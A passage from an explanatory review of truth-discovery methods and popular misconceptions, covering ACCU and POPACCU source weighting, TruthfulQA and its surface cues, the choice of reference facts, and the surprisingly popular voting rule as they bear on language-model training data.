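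The researchers tried this on only one small model. The method also takes the original preferences as its target, so it would preserve a mistaken ranking of sources just as well as a correct one.

### Trust that depends on the claim

A source's record on one subject may not carry over to another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far models extend a source's record from one kind of claim to another. Six models read about two people in a fictional village who forecast the river's level each week. According to a log, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10.

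The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim was to be true when one or the other forecaster endorsed it. For new river forecasts, they gave ratings 16 to 41 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed the claim, depending on the model. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, taking the two records at face value would give probabilities of 90% and 50%, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to that difference, while GPT-5's was only 19 points.

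These results show that models can use a source's record when the prompt supplies it. Five of the six models also applied the record to the hidden causes of village events, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever. The better forecaster's endorsement was worth 18 to 30 points more for these natural explanations, but at most 6 points more for spiritual explanations of the same events, such as burial-ground spirits.

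The models rated the spiritual claims close to zero when nobody endorsed them, so a source may have had little room to change the rating. Guan therefore set the same test in a village where people believed in spirits, which raised the ratings without an endorsement. The gap persisted in four of the five models but disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

The forecaster's explanation for the successful forecasts also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, their endorsement of a natural explanation was worth 5 to 18 points less, even though the log was the same.

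Models' judgments of credibility also depended more than people's on whether the speaker suited the subject. In an earlier study across 24 countries, people found meaningless New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly did the opposite, but usually favored the scientist once Guan reworded the statements in the language of physics.

Applying a source's track record only to related subjects can be reasonable, since skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits. But the models set these limits partly by vocabulary, and none of the explanations could be checked against a known correct answer. The experiments therefore can't show whether these limits would make a model more accurate.

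### Rating documents before answering

The most direct way to use a model's source ratings is to have the model judge documents before it answers from them. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ConflictScore* on TruthfulQA, with ten web pages for each question. In their main method, the model checks each claim in its answer against every page, then answers again after seeing where the pages disagree. This raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.6% to 85.0%.

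When a model also rated the pages' trustworthiness first, accuracy rose to 85.2%, a gain of only one or two questions. The researchers ran this version on one model and call it preliminary.

Their method sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. One model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, and it first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the second look, it switched to "yes" and cited four pages that it called authoritative, all of which stated that chewing gum is illegal too.

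## When most sources repeat the same false belief

The four pages about chewing gum in Singapore all made the same mistake, and they may not have copied it from one another. A popular misconception is a false belief that many people hold, so many sources repeat it. Truth discovery and next-token training both handle errors best when they are spread over many wrong answers, but a misconception concentrates them on one.

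ACCU assumes that independent sources rarely choose the same wrong answer, but people who grew up with the same story will repeat it independently. ACCU also assumes that its sources are good, which Dong and colleagues define as being more likely, for each data item, to give the true value than any particular false one. A carefully edited encyclopedia can meet this condition on thousands of items but fail it on the few where its writers believe a myth.

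When most sources repeat the same false belief, adding more sources makes a majority vote less accurate. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* cites the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less reliable. For example, if each source has a 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority among 11 independent sources is right about 25% of the time, and among 101 only about 2%.

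In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so taking a majority vote counted that shared knowledge repeatedly and pushed the result toward low prices.

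### Six sources against two

Suppose six sources with an accuracy of 0.6 repeat a myth, and two sources with an accuracy of 0.95 give the true answer. With ten possible false values, ACCU gives each of the six a vote of 2.71 and each of the two a vote of 5.25. The myth gets a total of 16.2 and the true answer gets 10.5, so ACCU assigns a probability of 0.997 to the myth being true.

ACCU is so confident because it spreads errors evenly over the ten false values. Even if all six sources were wrong, they would have only a one in 100,000 chance of picking the same value. If the myth is the only plausible false answer, then $n = 1$ and sources that are wrong must agree. Each vote for the myth shrinks to 0.41 and each vote for the truth to 2.94, so the truth wins by 5.9 to 2.4, with a probability of 0.97. The truth also wins with two possible false values but loses with three.

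Setting $n$ to 1 doesn't help if accurate sources repeat the myth too. If one of the two accurate sources joins the other six in repeating it, its vote cancels the vote of the remaining accurate source, and the myth wins with a probability of 0.92.

### Letting the data show which errors are popular

The right value of $n$ varies by question, and nobody knows it in advance. In *Less is More*, Dong, Saha and Srivastava replaced it with the spread of answers that the sources give. Their model, POPACCU, supposes that a particular answer is true and calculates how popular each wrong answer would then have to be.

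Suppose $m$ sources make claims about a data item and $k_v$ of them claim $v$. If $v$ is true, the other $m - k_v$ claims are errors, and a false value $u$ accounts for a share $k_u/(m-k_v)$ of them. POPACCU uses this share where ACCU uses $1/n$:

$$P(\Psi \mid v \text{ true}) = \prod_{S \in \mathcal{S}_v} A(S) \prod_{S \notin \mathcal{S}_v} (1-A(S))\,\frac{k_{u(S)}}{m-k_v}$$

where $u(S)$ is the value that source $S$ claims. In the example of six sources against two, only two answers appear, so whichever is false accounts for all the errors. POPACCU therefore gives the truth a probability of 0.97, the same as ACCU with $n = 1$.

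If we add four more sources with an accuracy of 0.6, each giving a wrong answer that no other source gives, the probability of the true answer falls to 0.63. Their errors show that the question has many possible wrong answers, which makes the agreement among the six harder to explain as a shared mistake.

Dong and colleagues prove that adding a good source never makes POPACCU less accurate on average, provided that the sources err independently. Adding good sources can make voting less accurate. For example, if a source that answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy votes with two independent sources that are each 60% accurate, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

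POPACCU did well on the flight data, where many sites copied the same errors. On one day's data, Li and colleagues measured a precision of 0.925 for POPACCU, 0.868 for ACCU and 0.864 for voting. POPACCU doesn't look for copying, but it can treat a widely copied error as a popular one. Its precision averaged 0.972 over the month but fell to 0.779 on its worst day, lower than voting's worst day (0.861). On stock prices, POPACCU averaged 0.912, slightly below voting at 0.922.

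### How a false majority confirms itself

The calculations for six sources against two assumed that each source's accuracy was known. When a method has to estimate accuracy from the same claims, a shared false belief distorts the estimates as well as the answer.

Suppose the eight sources answer 100 yes-or-no questions, 20 of which concern popular myths. On the other 80 questions, the six conventional sources are right 80% of the time, the two dissenters are right 95% of the time, and the majority answer is always right. On the 20 myths, the six are always wrong and the two are always right. The true accuracy is therefore 0.64 for each conventional source and 0.96 for each dissenter.

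A method that starts from majority votes counts the myths as true. It estimates an accuracy of 0.84 for the six sources and 0.76 for the two dissenters, so the worse sources look better. Weighting the votes by these estimates increases the myths' lead, and further rounds don't change the ranking. POPACCU gives the same result because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. In this example, the worse sources rank higher once myths make up more than about 13% of the questions.

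The same thing happened in the flight data, where the copying sites received high accuracy estimates and the sites with the correct times received lower ones. Li and colleagues found that TruthFinder's precision rose from 0.793 to 0.957 when it used accuracies measured against the airlines' data. Every method they tested beat voting when it used the measured accuracies, so the problem was the accuracy estimates rather than the weighted vote.

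### TruthfulQA

The best-known test of whether language models repeat misconceptions is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tried these on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

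The best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. Frequency matching would explain both results, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the misconceptions in it. The researchers had picked many of the questions to make GPT-3 fail, but the trend also appeared in other model families.

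Post-training has since raised models' scores on TruthfulQA. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the benchmark before post-training, but much better after it. Joshi and colleagues also raised the score of Alpaca, a small chatbot, by training it further on true answers to some of the questions. In both cases, people supplied judgments that the pretraining corpus did not contain.

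Current scores on the benchmark are hard to interpret. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models come close to human accuracy on a two-choice version that the benchmark's creators released in 2025. But a small model, Granite 3.3 8B, had the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, with only 66.9%. The leaderboard probably omits results for the strongest models.

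Models may also score well on TruthfulQA because they saw its questions during training. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, concluded that the benchmark no longer separates models well for this reason. They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong.

Many of the answers can be identified as true or false from their wording alone. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier labeled 68.9% of answers correctly as true or false, where guessing would give 50%. The number of negative words was the most useful feature, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. This cue is partly due to the subject, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no".

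The cue matters for research on internal truth signals because a classifier fitted to a model's activations on TruthfulQA could learn to detect negation instead of truth. Namjoo and colleagues tested this by fitting linear classifiers to the activations of nine models and trying them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the negative words, hedging and greater length. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time. After the researchers removed the 314 most revealing of the benchmark's 790 answer pairs and refitted the classifier, it chose the true answer 45.0% of the time. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly after refitting.

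But surface cues don't seem to explain most of the differences between models. Fourteen models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned set of 476 pairs as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

### Which reference facts help

When most sources share a false belief, their agreement makes them look reliable, which in turn makes the belief look true. Reference facts can correct this, but only if they cover some of the myths. The table continues the 100-question example. It shows the accuracies a method would estimate from different sets of reference facts, and the probability it would then give to the truth on a myth outside the reference set.

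| Basis for the accuracy estimates | Six conventional sources | Two dissenters | Probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes, no reference facts | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.0005 |
| Reference facts on the 80 ordinary questions | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| A representative sample of all 100 questions | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The same, but wrong on a quarter of the myths | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

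Using reference facts about ordinary questions ranks the six sources correctly but overstates their reliability on myths. This is a problem for Li and colleagues' otherwise sensible suggestion to base the starting accuracies on data items where the sources mostly agree. Such items are easy to find and usually right, but they leave out disputes where a myth might be losing support and include any myth that nearly every source repeats.

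A method can also make better use of a small set of reference facts by learning which features accurate sources share, as *SLiMFast* (2015) does. In most of its tests, it beat ACCU and similar methods by more than 10%, and by up to 25% on genomics data with very few claims per source. But the features could be misleading if reputable sites and their readers share a misconception.

### Who should choose them

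The case for letting experts choose the reference facts is that they have evidence most web pages lack. An epidemiologist who says a vaccine doesn't cause autism relies on studies of many children, while a thousand pages that say it does may all rely on a single story. A named panel that publishes its list of facts would also be easier to criticize than reliability weights estimated from a corpus.

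But expert majorities have been wrong, sometimes for decades. Most geologists rejected continental drift after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and did not accept that continents move until the 1960s. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. Scoring sources against a reference list from 1950 would have lowered the rating of any source that was right about either subject. In the last row of the table, the experts share only five of the 20 myths, which is enough for the myths to win again on the other 15.

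Experts can also disagree without anyone being wrong. On stock data, Li and colleagues scored Bloomberg's accuracy at 0.83 and Google Finance's at 0.94, and they suggest that Bloomberg may define some figures differently. In one case that Dong and colleagues checked by hand, many web pages contradicted Freebase, but both values seemed plausible. Bang and colleagues warn that any test of factual accuracy needs an outside authority, which can itself be controversial.

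Whoever controls the list would also influence the answers of every model trained with it, including on questions that the list doesn't mention. That is a reason to prefer facts established by a direct test over those based on expert agreement. For example, when Prelec and colleagues asked dermatologists to judge pictures of skin lesions, they used only biopsied lesions, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures. Many disputed questions in history or economics have no such test. For those, a developer could give each reference fact a probability below 1, so that strong contrary evidence could overturn it. The developer could also check how much the results change with lists from different panels.

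### Reliability by subject

Scoring sources separately for each subject has had mixed results on real data, though it seems a natural remedy because a site can be excellent on baseball and full of medical myths. In their earlier study of extracted triples, Dong and colleagues raised POPACCU's ranking score from 0.514 to 0.525 by scoring each predicate on a site separately. Part of that gain may reflect how well the software extracted each predicate. In Li and colleagues' tests on the flight data, separate scores for each type of figure lowered one method's precision from 0.844 to 0.833 on one day, but raised its average precision over the month from 0.866 to 0.956.

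Scoring each subject separately makes popular misconceptions harder to correct when there are no reference facts. Suppose the 20 myths in the example are all about health. A method that uses majority votes to score sources on health alone would give the six conventional sources an accuracy of 1 and the two dissenters an accuracy of 0. The dissenters' good record on the other 80 questions would no longer count. With reliable reference facts about health, separate scores would show that the six are wrong about it, which an overall score would partly hide.

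A developer therefore needs reference facts in every subject that gets its own score. The need is greatest in subjects with many misconceptions, where people are also most likely to dispute which facts to use.

### Text that repeats a myth to deny it

Some apparent support for a myth comes from pages that reject it. A page might include the sentence "Many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg." Software that looks for a city near the words "the capital of" could extract both claims, or only the false one.

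Such misreadings can change which answer scores higher. Suppose three of the six sources that seemed to repeat the myth were debunking it and gave the true answer in the next sentence. With ten possible false values, correcting the three misreadings lowers the myth's score from 16.2 to 8.1 and raises the truth's from 10.5 to 18.6. Knowledge-Based Trust's extraction layer might not catch them, because several extractors could misread the same sentence in the same way.

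The remedy is to record whether the page asserts a claim, denies it or attributes it to other people. A denial such as "Philadelphia is not the capital" names no alternative, so ACCU has no value to count. The Latent Truth Model can use such a denial more easily because it treats each value as a separate true-or-false question.

Negative words don't reliably show which pages are debunking a myth. Some myths are denials, such as the belief that astronauts never landed on the moon. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 questions to reverse the usual cues, and a classifier that used only the six surface features got all of them wrong. A language model that reads the whole passage should do better, but it would have to recognize irony, quotation and corrections that come several paragraphs later.

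A filter that removed every page containing a myth would discard these corrections, along with the information that many people hold the belief.

### Surprisingly popular answers

That information can sometimes identify the truth. The writer who mentions Harrisburg knows the right answer and knows that many people get it wrong. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital usually expects everyone else to agree. Prelec and colleagues built a voting rule on this difference. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

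They explain the rule with a simplified model of two statements, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (false) and that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (true). People in the model know how common "yes" answers would be if a statement were true and how common they would be if it were false, but they don't know whether it is true.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
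| Average confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes expected if the statement is true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes expected if the statement is false | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical in both cases but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, however many people take part. Prelec and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The predictions provide the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

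To see why, write $Y_T$ for the share of "yes" votes if the statement is true and $Y_F$ for the share if it is false. A person who gives the statement a probability $b$ of being true should predict

$$b\,Y_T + (1-b)\,Y_F$$

"Yes" is more common when the statement is true, so $Y_T$ is larger than $Y_F$ and every prediction lies between them. The actual share of "yes" answers is $Y_T$ if the statement is true, which is above the predictions, and $Y_F$ if it is false, which is below them.

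For questions with several answers, let $f_k$ be the share of people who choose answer $k$, and let $p_{k \to i}$ be the average share that those people predict for answer $i$. The rule picks the answer with the highest value of

$$V(k) = f_k \sum_i \frac{p_{k \to i}}{p_{i \to k}}$$

In the Philadelphia model, "yes" voters expect 1/7 of people to say "no", and "no" voters expect 5/7 to say "yes". This gives "no" a score of 2.0 and "yes" a score of 0.8. The proof for questions with several possible answers assumes that the people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

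Across 490 questions on state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals alone, it made 48% fewer. For art, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which corrected the professionals' bias towards low prices.

The trivia questions come closest to testing popular misconceptions, because Prelec and colleagues chose them so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The rule reduced errors on them by only 14%. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. Apparently people had little idea what others believed, so their predictions could seldom overturn the majority answer.

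The rule also depends on a minority having good evidence. If nobody knows the truth, or if the evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong. People may also misjudge how common a fringe belief is. Suppose 5% of people think the moon landings were fake and expect 10% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 3% to say so. The average prediction is then about 3.4%, which is below the actual 5%, so the rule picks "fake".

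The rule is attractive because nobody has to name the experts in advance. Sebastian Seung, one of its inventors, told PsyPost that it is still democratic because it assumes only that someone has specialized knowledge, without specifying who. It could therefore avoid some of the disputes over who should choose reference facts.

Applying the method to a pretraining corpus would require each source to include a prediction of what other sources claim, as well as its own claim. Most pages contain only the claim. Phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" give a rough prediction, but they appear mainly on pages that disagree with the majority, including conspiracy sites. A publisher could also promote a claim by falsely stating that few people believe it.

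*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines answers from several language models without needing stated predictions. Its methods use correlations between the models' answers, estimated over many questions without knowing which answers are right, and they beat majority voting in every setting tested. A developer might estimate similar correlations between websites from the claims they make. But language models are trained on much the same web pages, and many of the same popular beliefs appear across websites. If every model or site in the group repeats a misconception, there is no informed minority answer, which the method needs.
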